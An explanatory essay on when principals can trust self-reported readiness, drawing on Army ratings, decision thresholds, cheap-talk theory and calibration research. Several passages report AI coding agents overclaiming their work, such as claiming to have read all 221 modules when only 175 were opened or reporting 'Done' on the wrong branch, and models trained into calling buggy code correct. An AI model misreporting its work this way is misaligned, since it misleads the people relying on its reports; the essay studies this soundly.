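# When to trust a subordinate's or AI system's own report that it is ready

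## What a readiness report is and the decision it informs

A readiness report is a statement by a person or an AI system that they can do a task or have completed one. Someone else usually has to use it to make a decision, such as whether to send a unit abroad or release a piece of software. The decision-maker asks for the report because the speaker tends to know more about the matter. But the speaker also often gains from being believed, which makes the report hard to use.

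In the US Army, a unit's own commander makes the report. Evaluators watch the unit train and record what they see against published standards. The commander then rates each mission-essential task (a task the unit must be able to perform together to do its job) as Trained, Practiced or Untrained. "Only commanders assess training", according to the Army's *MET Assessment Initiates the Training Management Cycle* (2026). The commander relies heavily on the evaluators' records, but the rating is still a judgement, and the commander may have to lower it later if enough trained people leave the unit.

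A coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code with little supervision, can be in a similar position. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which such agents were given the 221 files of a payments service and asked for a one-page "go" or "no-go" on releasing it. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". The log of its actions shows that it opened only 175. It caught three of the four defects that the researchers had planted, but missed the fourth, a running balance that ignores the direction of each entry, which was in a file it never opened. A manager who acted on a "go" from such a review would be releasing the service without knowing that 46 files had not been checked.

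In both cases, a principal has to rely on an agent. The principal is the person or body that decides whether the agent may act. The agent is the person or AI system that reports on its own readiness and would then act. Clearance is the principal's permission to go ahead. Readiness is the agent's true probability of doing the specified task to the required standard. The principal cannot observe that probability and has to estimate it from the report and other available information.

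A unit or system can only be ready for a particular task. The U.S. Army's training manual, *FM 7-0* (2021), defines a standard as the proficiency needed to accomplish a task "under a specified set of conditions", so a unit that can cross a river by day may not be ready to cross it at night under fire. The Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), since replaced by a 2022 edition, required separate reports on a unit's readiness for what it was designed to do and for the mission it had actually received. Readiness can differ widely depending on which tasks are counted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found in *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) that the F-35 fighter fleet could perform at least one of its missions 44% of the time in fiscal year 2025 and all of them 25% of the time.

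The description should also include the level of authority. When a coding agent only drafts a release brief, a human reader can catch its mistakes before they affect customers. If the same agent is allowed to release the software itself, that check is gone, so a good outcome is less likely even though the agent's skill has not changed.

### The clearance threshold

How ready is ready enough? Suppose that clearing an agent who succeeds gains the principal an amount G, that clearing one who fails loses L, and that waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability of success, clearance is worth on average

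pG − (1 − p)L.

This is at least zero exactly when

p ≥ L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the clearance threshold, the lowest probability of success at which the principal is right to give clearance. With G = 1 and L = 9 it is 0.9, because it takes nine successes to offset one failure. Under these stakes, clearing an agent with an 80% chance of success loses 1 on average (0.8 gained against 1.8 lost).

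Medicine has used this rule since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Their model, described in *The threshold model revisited*, compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating, given the probability that the patient is ill. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the resulting threshold as the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit of treating an ill one. This is the same formula as L / (G + L).

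The medical version also shows that gains and losses are measured against what would happen by waiting. In the examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. The same adjustment applies to a principal for whom delay is harmful. If waiting brings a loss of 1 instead of 0, and the stakes are otherwise G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

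When waiting is worth 0, the threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, which the principal can sometimes change. For example, if engineers can reverse a software release within minutes, L might fall from 9 to 1, which would lower the threshold to 0.5. The stakes are hard to quantify. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that medical researchers have no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, which varies with the patient's condition and with how each clinician weighs risks and benefits. But a rough ratio is still useful. If a principal knows only that a failure loses between five and twenty times what a success gains, the threshold lies between 0.83 and 0.95.

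### How much a report adds

The principal starts with an estimate of the agent's readiness, based on past results or on how similar agents have done. Bayes' rule determines how much a report should change that estimate. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every agent is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, so the principal is unsure only which kind this one is.

If half of 200 agents are ready, the starting probability of readiness is 0.5. Ready agents say "ready" 95% of the time, and unready ones say it 60% of the time, whether from hope or calculation. The principal then hears "ready" from 95 ready agents and 60 unready ones, so an agent who says "ready" has a 95/155, or about 0.61, probability of being ready. With the stakes from the earlier example, clearing that agent would lose about 2.9 on average.

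The rule can also be written in odds, which shows how informative a report must be. The odds that the agent is ready, after the report, equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how often ready agents say "ready" divided by how often unready agents do. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A principal who starts from even odds needs a ratio of 9 to reach a probability of 0.9, which is odds of nine to one. If ready agents still say "ready" 95% of the time, unready ones must say it no more than about 10.6% of the time.

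The report can be weaker evidence when the agent is already likely to succeed. If 80% of the agent's group succeed, a ratio of 2.25 is enough to raise the probability of success to 0.9. But for the freely given "ready" in the example to raise it to 0.9, the principal would already have to believe the agent was 85% likely to succeed.

In the same population, an agent's report that it is not ready is much more telling. Only 5 ready agents say this, against 40 unready ones, so the report lowers the probability of readiness from 0.5 to 0.11. Whether either answer matters depends on the principal's threshold for clearing the agent. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to change how the doctor manages the patient, and the same is true of a readiness report. A principal with a threshold of 0.3 would have cleared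 the agent without a report, but should stop on hearing "not ready". A principal with a threshold of 0.55 would have refused, but should clear the agent on hearing "ready". At a threshold of 0.9, the principal should refuse whatever the agent says, so the report doesn't help with the decision even though it changes the probability.

The analysis so far treats the 95% and the 60% as fixed, but they may change with the agents' incentives. If unready agents want clearance and face no penalty for a false "ready", they have every reason to say it as often as ready agents do, and the likelihood ratio then falls to 1. This is the problem of cheap talk, which means statements that agents can make without penalty and that the principal cannot check before deciding.

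### Where the errors come from

An unready agent may say "ready" because it mistakenly believes it is. Skills fade between exercises, and a commander who remembers last year's performance may rate a unit on skills it has since lost. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a collection of false completion claims, describes an agent that had to add a dropdown menu for internet domains to a web page. The agent changed one form and the code behind it, the program built without errors, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. Other controls on the same page still took typed text. An agent that never looked at those controls could make that report in good faith, having taken the successful build as proof that the feature worked.

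The agent may also know the truth and shade it. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) argues that untruthfulness is surprisingly common in the US military and that the institution encourages much of it. Financial incentives can also distort a figure that looks like a measurement. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, earned fees tied to the share of time that the aircraft could perform all their missions. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the company and the Pentagon's programme office adjusted the recorded rate upward, citing causes outside the company's control, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). GAO estimated that Lockheed would have earned roughly half as much on the unadjusted rates. The adjustments may have been a fair way to judge a contractor whom the military services had delayed, but they made the rate a poor guide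 to how many aircraft could fly, because jets grounded by someone else's delay still couldn't fly.

A third possibility is that both sides are honest but mean different things by "ready". US Air Force tankers exist mainly to refuel other aircraft in flight, but they also carry cargo and patients. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) reports that a tanker could count as "mission capable" if it could do any one of these jobs, even if its refuelling equipment did not work. In January 2025 the command responsible told units to stop counting KC-46A tankers as mission capable if they could not refuel other aircraft. Coding agents and their users can also mean different things by "done". One agent in the collection of false completion claims merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a new branch in the main repository and reported "Done". The user had asked it to update a pull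 request (a proposed change awaiting review), but the pull request drew on a different branch and so had not changed.

The causes call for different remedies. An agent that does not know whether it is ready needs testing, one that shades the truth needs a reason not to, and a misunderstanding over words needs a definition. The causes can look alike from the outside. In another run of the payments review, GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". Smyth and colleagues found that this was true, but that the agent had never opened 85 of them. A file can be compiled without being read, but most users would take the sentence to mean that the agent had read them all. The sentence does not show whether the agent meant to mislead, so the researchers judge reports against the log of actions and leave intent aside.

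Reports can also understate readiness. An older edition of the U.S. Army regulation on unit status directed commanders to "neither mask nor exaggerate readiness deficiencies", and a unit short of spare parts or training time has an obvious motive to exaggerate them. A definition can understate readiness even when nobody has a motive to. GAO also notes that the Air Force's stricter category, "fully mission capable", excludes tankers that can refuel but cannot do some other job. A principal who believes an understatement loses G, the gain from a success that never happens. Such an error is less of a worry than an overstatement when L is nine times G, but it can be more of one where waiting is dangerous.

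### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that gives a probability of success tells the principal more than one that only says "ready." Its probabilities can be poorly calibrated or discriminate poorly, and these two faults have very different consequences. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual success rates, so that it succeeds at 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail.

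Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measure overconfidence and discrimination separately. They calculate overconfidence by subtracting the true success rate from the average predicted rate. They measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen successful task a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

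Consider two agents that each forecast four tasks and succeed at the first two.

| Task | Outcome | Agent A's forecast | Agent B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | success | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 | failure | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | failure | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Both agents' forecasts average 0.8 and both succeed half the time, so both are overconfident by 0.3. Agent A gives every success a higher forecast than every failure, so its AUROC is 1. If it had swapped its forecasts for tasks 2 and 3, one of the four pairs of a success and a failure would be in the wrong order and its AUROC would be 0.75. Agent B gives every task the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5.

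Now suppose a success gains 1 and a failure loses 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5. A principal who takes the forecasts at face value clears every task and nets 0 from either agent. One who has learned from past results to subtract 0.3 gets 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 from agent A, clears the first two tasks and gains 2. The same correction turns all four of agent B's forecasts into 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the principal choose among the tasks. Because agent B gave every task the same forecast, no arithmetic on its numbers can separate them. The principal has to tell the tasks apart some other way, for instance by testing the agent on each kind of task.

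Barkan and colleagues showed how correcting a bias toward accepting tasks can raise profits. They offered language models a series of coding contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and chose the contracts so that a model could do half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, learned to accept only about half the contracts. Its profits rose, although its AUROC, a measure of how well its confidence separated the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, did not. Declining contracts at random would have earned it nothing on average, since each was an even bet. The profit came from an existing ability to rank tasks, which the model had wasted by accepting too many contracts.

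To correct for the bias, the principal needs a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes on similar tasks, and the bias must stay constant. An agent that learns of the 0.3 deduction and wants clearance can add 0.3 to its next forecast. A respectable AUROC doesn't guarantee that the principal can rely on the forecasts either, because it averages over all pairs of tasks, while a principal with a high threshold cares mostly about the few highest forecasts. The agents in the Bayes example, who said "ready" 95% of the time when they were and 60% of the time when they were not, have an AUROC of 0.675, which is well above chance. Yet after hearing "ready", the principal could put the probability that an agent was ready at only 0.61, below the threshold of 0.9.

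## When a costless report can carry information

Even a "ready" that is only cheap talk may carry information. The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that although the words have no direct consequences for the speaker, the listener's response can have large ones. In their example, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one for an applicant called Sally. It wants her in the demanding job if her ability is high and in the other if it is low, and at first it thinks each equally likely. Suppose Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and would be miserable in it if she were not. Then she will tell the firm the truth, and the firm can believe her, although nothing prevents her from lying.

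Theorists look for an equilibrium, in which the agent has a way of speaking and the principal has a way of responding, and neither would gain by changing theirs alone. The principal's beliefs after each message must also follow, by Bayes' rule, from how the agent actually speaks. It is an equilibrium for Sally to tell the truth and the firm to believe her. It is also an equilibrium for her to talk at random and the firm to ignore her and always offer the undemanding job, because her words don't affect the offer and give the firm no information.

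Game theorists call this second outcome babbling, and every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when the two sides want the same thing. People who share a language start from what a statement usually means and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But because babbling is always possible, theorists can prove that a report carries no information, but not that it will carry any.

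### Agents who always want clearance

Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. If the firm gave the demanding job to anyone who claimed high ability, Sally would claim it whether or not she had it, and the firm would learn nothing from her claim.

A longer or more solemn statement doesn't help. In *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture, Smith shows that if a sender always wants the receiver to choose a higher action, all the messages in use must lead to the same action. If two messages led to different actions, anyone sending the one that led to the lower action would do better to send the other. Likewise, if a detailed written assurance that nobody can check brought clearance more often than a plain "ready", unready agents would write it too.

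This argument doesn't apply to other kinds of evidence that unready agents can't copy as easily. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of a doctor's diploma, which is informative because a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties. He also describes a pianist who can prove by playing that she plays at least at a certain level, though she can't prove that she plays no better. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, treats the pianist's situation, in which people can withhold information but not lie, as a separate branch of the theory from cheap talk.

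### What two-way decisions require

The truthful Sally and the Sally who always wants the better job are extremes. In *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) study the cases between them for a principal with exactly two options, such as "go" and "wait". In their model, the agent knows the state, which could be its level of readiness. The principal and the agent each strictly prefer one option in every state, and the principal's preferred option varies by state.

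Kamada and Siththaranjan call preferences aligned if both sides want "go" in at least one state and both want "wait" in at least one other. Without alignment, no informative equilibrium exists, whatever the size of the gains and losses and however likely each state is. With alignment, one exists for some sizes of the gains and losses but perhaps not for others. It exists for all sizes only if the two sides also agree in every state, which they call strong alignment.

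The proof of the impossibility result starts by assuming that an informative equilibrium exists. The principal must then be more likely to choose "go" after some messages than after others. An agent who wants "go" will send a message that makes "go" most likely, and one who wants "wait" will send a message that makes "go" least likely. No agent sends a message in between, so in practice the principal has only two responses.

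Suppose there is no state in which both sides want "go". Then whenever the agent sends the message that makes "go" more likely, the principal would prefer to wait if it knew the state. The principal can work this out, so it always waits when it hears that message. The message then cannot make "go" more likely, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning in reverse shows that there must also be a state in which both sides want "wait". An agent who wants clearance in every state fails this second requirement.

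Partial alignment isn't enough because the agent will also ask to go in cases where only the agent wants to. If these cases are common, or if going ahead in them would be very harmful, the principal should refuse, even though some of the agents asking for clearance deserve it. When the two sides agree in every case, the agent asks to go exactly when the principal would choose to.

Kamada and Siththaranjan also show that if any informative equilibrium exists, there is one in which the agent gets its preferred option in every state. Acting on the report is then the same as letting the agent decide. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *Accept or Reject?* for organisations that accept or reject projects. If an adviser's bias is small, relying on its cheap talk is equivalent to delegating the decision. So a principal that wouldn't let an agent make the decision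 shouldn't clear it on its word alone.

Better communication procedures can't solve this. With two options, Kamada and Siththaranjan find that the principal gains nothing from committing in advance to a rule for responding, having a mediator pass on the messages, or holding several rounds of discussion. A longer rating scale doesn't help either, because two messages are enough to reproduce any equilibrium. The principal has to change the agent's incentives or get evidence from somewhere else.

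A third option can make a costless report informative, for example if the principal can also clear the agent to work under supervision. Kamada and Siththaranjan construct a game in which the two sides rank three options in exactly opposite orders in every state, yet the agent conveys some information and both do better than they would if its messages were uninformative. After one message, the principal is indifferent between the two extreme options and picks one at random. After the other, it picks the middle option. The agent prefers the gamble in some states and the middle option in others, so its choice of message reveals something about the state.

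Even an agent who always wants clearance can give useful information about which task it should be cleared for. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Similarly, suppose an agent's readiness for each of two tasks is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and the principal will clear at most one task. The agent's readiness averages 1/2 for a task picked at random and 2/3 for the task it names as its stronger one. A principal with a threshold of 0.6 would refuse both tasks without the report but should clear the named one with it. This only works if the agent doesn't care which task it gets. Wolitzky warns that even slight preferences could determine what the sender says.

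### The agent's own stake

Most agents have something to lose if they go ahead and fail, though often less than the principal has. How much is enough? Suppose that the agent gains B if the principal clears it and it succeeds, loses K if the principal clears it and it fails, and gets 0 if the principal holds it back. If its readiness is p, clearance is worth pB − (1 − p)K to the agent. It therefore wants clearance when

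p ≥ K / (B + K) = a.

This is the formula for the principal's clearance threshold, with the agent's stakes in place of the principal's. If K is 0, then a is 0 and the agent always wants clearance.

Suppose the agent's readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and call the principal's threshold r. If r is above one half, the principal would refuse without a report, because average readiness is only one half. If the principal acts on the report, the agent will say "ready" whenever its readiness is at least a. The readiness of agents who say "ready" then ranges evenly from a to 1 and averages (1 + a)/2. The principal should clear them only if

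(1 + a)/2 ≥ r, or equivalently a ≥ 2r − 1.

For r = 0.9, this requires a to be at least 0.8, so K must be at least 4B. If an agent loses only as much from failure as it gains from success, then a = 0.5. Its "ready" then implies an average readiness of 0.75, which is too low.

| Principal's threshold r | Principal's loss from failure per unit of gain (L/G) | Lowest a at which "ready" is worth following | Lowest K/B |
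|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.98 | 49 |

The agent doesn't have to be as cautious as the principal. A principal who loses nine times as much from a failure as it gains from a success breaks even if it relies on agents for whom the ratio is only four. Its gains from agents whose chance of success is above 0.9 offset its losses on agents between 0.8 and 0.9. With G = 1 and L = 9, the report is worth most when K is 9B, because the agent's threshold then matches the principal's. The principal then gains an average of 0.05 for every agent it asks.

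These figures depend only slightly on the assumption that all levels of readiness are equally likely. If the likelihood of each level is instead proportional to the level itself, so that high readiness is more common than low, the lowest workable K for r = 0.9 falls from 4B to about 3.8B. A principal whose threshold is exactly one half can follow the report of any agent with something to lose. Smith derives the same result from a slightly different model, in which the sender's advice is informative unless the sender prefers the same action in every state.

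For an employee, K depends on whether a failure will affect them personally. K is very large for a skydiver who packs her own parachute. It is small for a project manager who will have moved to another post before the faults appear, or for a committee member who shares the blame with others. A principal can raise K by recording who declared the work ready, or by having that person carry out the task. Repeated dealings also raise K, because a failure makes the agent less likely to get clearance later.

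Bonuses for going ahead successfully have the opposite effect. If K is 4 and B rises from 1 to 2, a falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the average readiness when the report is "ready" falls from 0.9 to 0.83. A principal who pays the larger bonus can no longer rely on the report.

Punishing people who say they aren't ready does similar damage. Suppose an agent loses D when the principal holds it back, perhaps because its superiors treat the admission as a failure. It now wants clearance whenever p ≥ (K − D)/(B + K). With B = 1, K = 4 and D = 1, its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and "ready" implies an average readiness of only 0.8. If D is as large as K, the agent wants clearance in every state, so a commander who punishes requests for delay as harshly as failure should expect all subordinates to report that they are ready, whether or not they are.

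### What plays the part of K in an AI system

An AI system has no salary or career, so B and K must stand for what its training has rewarded and penalised. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, B is 1 and K is 0. A guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so a model that maximises its score will always answer.

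The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. This is the same as the agent's threshold. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so K is 9B.

Stating the penalty may not be enough if the model's training never applied one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven leading models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models almost never declined to answer school mathematics problems, although declining every question would have given them a higher expected score.

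Training with the penalty worked much better. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised it from 0 to 10 in training a small model on harder mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% of the total. The model also declined about a third of the problems. Too large a penalty can make a model decline every problem, as an even smaller model did on a set of logic puzzles after training with a penalty of 20.

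A principal can't easily adjust a threshold that comes from training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty produces one threshold, so adapting to tasks where errors would do more or less harm generally means retraining the model or choosing a different one. The same model's "ready" might therefore be good enough for a draft that someone will read but not for a release of payments software, even if the user explains the difference in the prompt.

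*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) comes close to showing babbling emerge from training. In its experiment, small language models judged whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "correct", which always earned a reward because nothing checked it. It could also answer "buggy" and supply an input meant to make the function fail, which earned a reward only if a test confirmed the failure. On faulty programs, the average reward for the honest answer was the reward for a confirmed bug multiplied by the model's chance of finding one.

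When the reward for answering "correct" was higher than that average, training usually ended with the model calling nearly every faulty program correct. Its verdict was then the same for good and bad code, so it gave the user no information. This never happened in training runs where the honest answer had the higher reward at the start.

The models may still have been able to tell the difference. In a logic task with the same reward structure, Bottman and Oblomkov took models that had stopped answering honestly and applied a simple classifier to their internal activations. The classifier still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

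Simply raising the reward for finding bugs isn't a safe remedy. When the average reward for the honest answer was three times that for "correct", two models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. A false "buggy" understates a program's readiness, so a reward scheme can produce understatements as well as overstatements.

### Why "not ready" is stronger evidence

Suppose again that the principal's threshold is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.8. If the agent says "not ready", its readiness is below 0.8, and the principal would be right to refuse. If it says "ready", its readiness could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and half of this range is below what the principal requires. More generally, when the agent is keener to go than the principal, both want to wait whenever the agent says "not ready", but they disagree in some of the cases where it says "ready".

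The difference matters most when the principal would go ahead by default. For example, without a report, a principal with a threshold of 0.4 would clear an agent whose readiness is unknown but averages 0.5. If the agent's own threshold is 0.3, "not ready" implies an average readiness of 0.15, and the principal should stop. The principal should act on "not ready" here for any agent threshold a above 0 and up to its own 0.4, so K can be tiny. But persuading a reluctant principal to go ahead can require a K several times B.

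Wolitzky describes the same intuition more generally in cheap-talk theory, where a sender known to exaggerate upward can credibly confess to being the lowest type because it has nothing to gain from a false confession.

If the agent benefits from being held back, "ready" becomes the more convincing report. For example, a unit that will receive spare parts or training time if it reports a shortage has a reason to say "not ready" when it is ready. If a principal hears "not ready" from an agent it believed would want clearance whether or not it was ready, the principal has probably misjudged what the agent stands to lose.

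### Ratings with several grades

When a principal is deciding how much to entrust to an agent, such as how large a task to assign or how closely to supervise it, a rating with several grades can convey more than a plain "ready". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when an informed sender's interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

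In the simplest case of the model, the agent's readiness t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The principal chooses a level of authority x and wants it to match t, so its loss is (x − t)². The agent wants slightly more authority than its readiness warrants, so its loss is (x − t − b)², where b is the agent's bias. Both sides know b.

The principal cannot get an exact figure by subtracting b from the agent's report, because the agent would add b to compensate. If the principal subtracted more, the agent would add more. But a report can be informative without being precise, as Farrell and Rabin point out. If the principal recognises only a few grades, the agent can exaggerate only by a whole grade, and that may bring it more authority than it wants.

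For an agent to report its grade truthfully, it must be indifferent between two adjacent grades when it is exactly on the boundary between them. The principal responds to each grade with the level of authority at its midpoint. An agent at the boundary t wants t + b, so it is indifferent only if t + b is halfway between the midpoints of the two grades. This requires each grade to be 4b wider than the one below it.

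If there are N grades and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, the number of usable grades is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. From lowest to highest, the grades have widths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

| Agent's bias b | Usable grades | Range of the top grade | Average readiness in the top grade |
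|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

At a bias of 0.05, the boundaries are near 0.13 and 0.47, so the top grade is four times as wide as the bottom one. An agent with the lowest rating is almost certainly unfit for the task, but an agent with the highest rating could have any chance of success from slightly under 50% to 100%. A principal who takes the top rating to mean "almost sure to succeed" will often be disappointed. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one grade is left, and the rating carries no information.

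Even coarse ratings can be useful. At a bias of 0.05, the principal's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 0.29 without a report to 0.13 with one. Three equal grades, honestly reported, would reduce it to 0.10. Wolitzky notes that in this version of the model the agent also prefers more informative reporting, because the principal allows for the bias on average and vagueness only adds error. But adding more grades to the form won't help. If the bias supports three grades, agents will convey at most three distinct meanings even on a ten-point scale.

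The US Army's ratings of Trained, Practiced and Untrained also form a three-grade scale, although they rest partly on evaluators' records and so aren't pure cheap talk. A headquarters that uses them only to decide whether to send a unit faces the two-option case, where a third grade adds nothing.

### When the principal misjudges the agent

All these results assume the principal knows the agent's stakes. If it doesn't, a few careless agents can make everyone's "ready" useless. Suppose most agents share the principal's threshold of 0.9, but some lose nothing by failing and always say "ready". With G = 1 and L = 9, the principal gains 0.05 on average for each careful agent it asks and loses 4 for each careless one. If more than one agent in 81 is careless, the principal should stop acting on the report. So few are enough because careful agents say "ready" only a tenth of the time, while careless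 ones always do.

The theory also assumes that agents lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people don't seem to lie as much as this would suggest. An agent that tells the truth even when lying would benefit it gives a more informative report than its incentives imply, and experiments on senders offer evidence of how much this helps. But a principal who relies on such honesty needs some evidence that the particular agent is honest in this way.

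Another assumption is that the agent knows whether it is ready. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) studies senders who may know nothing about the matter. If the uninformed senders want the receiver to take a higher action, such as granting more authority, the receiver does worse than if every sender were informed. Informed senders also do worse on average, because they can communicate less when the receiver knows that a sender may be ignorant.

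Overconfidence is harder to deal with than ignorance, because an overconfident agent thinks it knows. An agent that sincerely overestimates its readiness by 0.1 will say "ready" once its true readiness reaches a − 0.1. For a principal with a threshold of 0.9, a must then be at least 0.9 instead of 0.8, which raises the lowest workable K from 4B to 9B. If the overestimate is 0.15, K must be at least 19B. At 0.2 or more, no finite penalty is enough, since a would have to be 1 or higher. Even if the agent is honest and has a great deal to lose, the principal shouldn't act on its "ready" without a correction or a check.

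## How well people judge their own readiness

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) separate in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is believing that one's own performance or chance of success is higher than it is. Overplacement is believing that one compares better with other people than one does. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate.

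Which error matters most depends on the principal's decision. A crew that overestimates its chance of crossing a river, putting it at 90% when it is really 70%, may get clearance it shouldn't have. If a commander asks for the best of five crews and all five step forward, at least four have ranked themselves too high, which is overplacement. A crew that expects the crossing to take four to five hours, when it could take anything from three to six, is overprecise even though its middle guess is right. A commander who relies on that estimate will leave too little slack in the schedule.

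A single probability of success can't be used to distinguish overestimating one's performance from being too certain of a belief, because someone who is too sure they answered a question correctly is making both errors. To separate them, Moore and Healy asked people about their total score on a set of questions, where someone can also be too sure that they did badly.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

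The 82 participants, recruited at Carnegie Mellon University, each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes: six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, they gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The researchers paid them for these forecasts under a rule that paid the most, on average, when they reported their honest beliefs.

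| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people thought they had about twice as many right answers as they did, and on easy ones they slightly underestimated their scores. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. But when people compared themselves with others, they rated themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high (overplacement) on easy ones.

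This can happen without vanity. People who have just finished a quiz have only a rough impression of how they did, so it makes sense for them to combine it with what they expected beforehand. For example, a person who expected to score 5 might give the impression a weight of 0.8 and the expectation a weight of 0.2. If everyone scores 1, this person's estimate of their own score will average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. They know even less about how others did, so when guessing another person's score they might give their own result a weight of only 0.5, which gives about 3. They have overestimated their own score and still believe they did worse than others. If everyone scores 9, the same weights give 8.2 for themselves and about 7 for others.

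A unit used to routine exercises is likely to overestimate itself when it first faces a much harder mission, even if its forecasts for routine work have been accurate. Even a team that says other teams would do better may be overestimating its own chance of success.

Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. For each forecast participants made of their own or someone else's score, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose total probability was closest to 90%. On average, participants were 90.5% sure that the actual score would fall within this range, but it did so only 73.1% of the time. The score fell within the range for 55.1% of forecasts made before the quiz and 85.6% of those made just after it.

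### How closely self-ratings track performance

The quiz takers were judging a short task they had just done. Broader self-ratings are a weaker guide to performance. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in fields from sport to medicine. The correlation between self-ratings and measured performance averaged 0.29, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If both follow bell curves, the person with the higher self-rating in a randomly chosen pair is the better performer about 59% of the time.

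The averages ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as spotting a liar, to 0.63 for language competence. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback accounts for much of the difference, since language learners constantly find out whether they have understood, while people seldom learn whether a stranger was lying. A larger, separate summary, *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, reports a correlation of 0.466 for language, from 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants. The figures for skills at work (0.26) and in medicine (0.22) are much lower.

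The correlation between self-assessments and performance may be weak partly because performance is measured imperfectly. Supervisors' ratings are themselves uncertain, and the correlation was 0.30 where researchers used objective tests but 0.22 where they relied on someone's judgement. In ten meta-analyses that also corrected for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35. These correlations measure how well self-assessments distinguish stronger performers from weaker ones, but not whether people rate themselves too high or too low.

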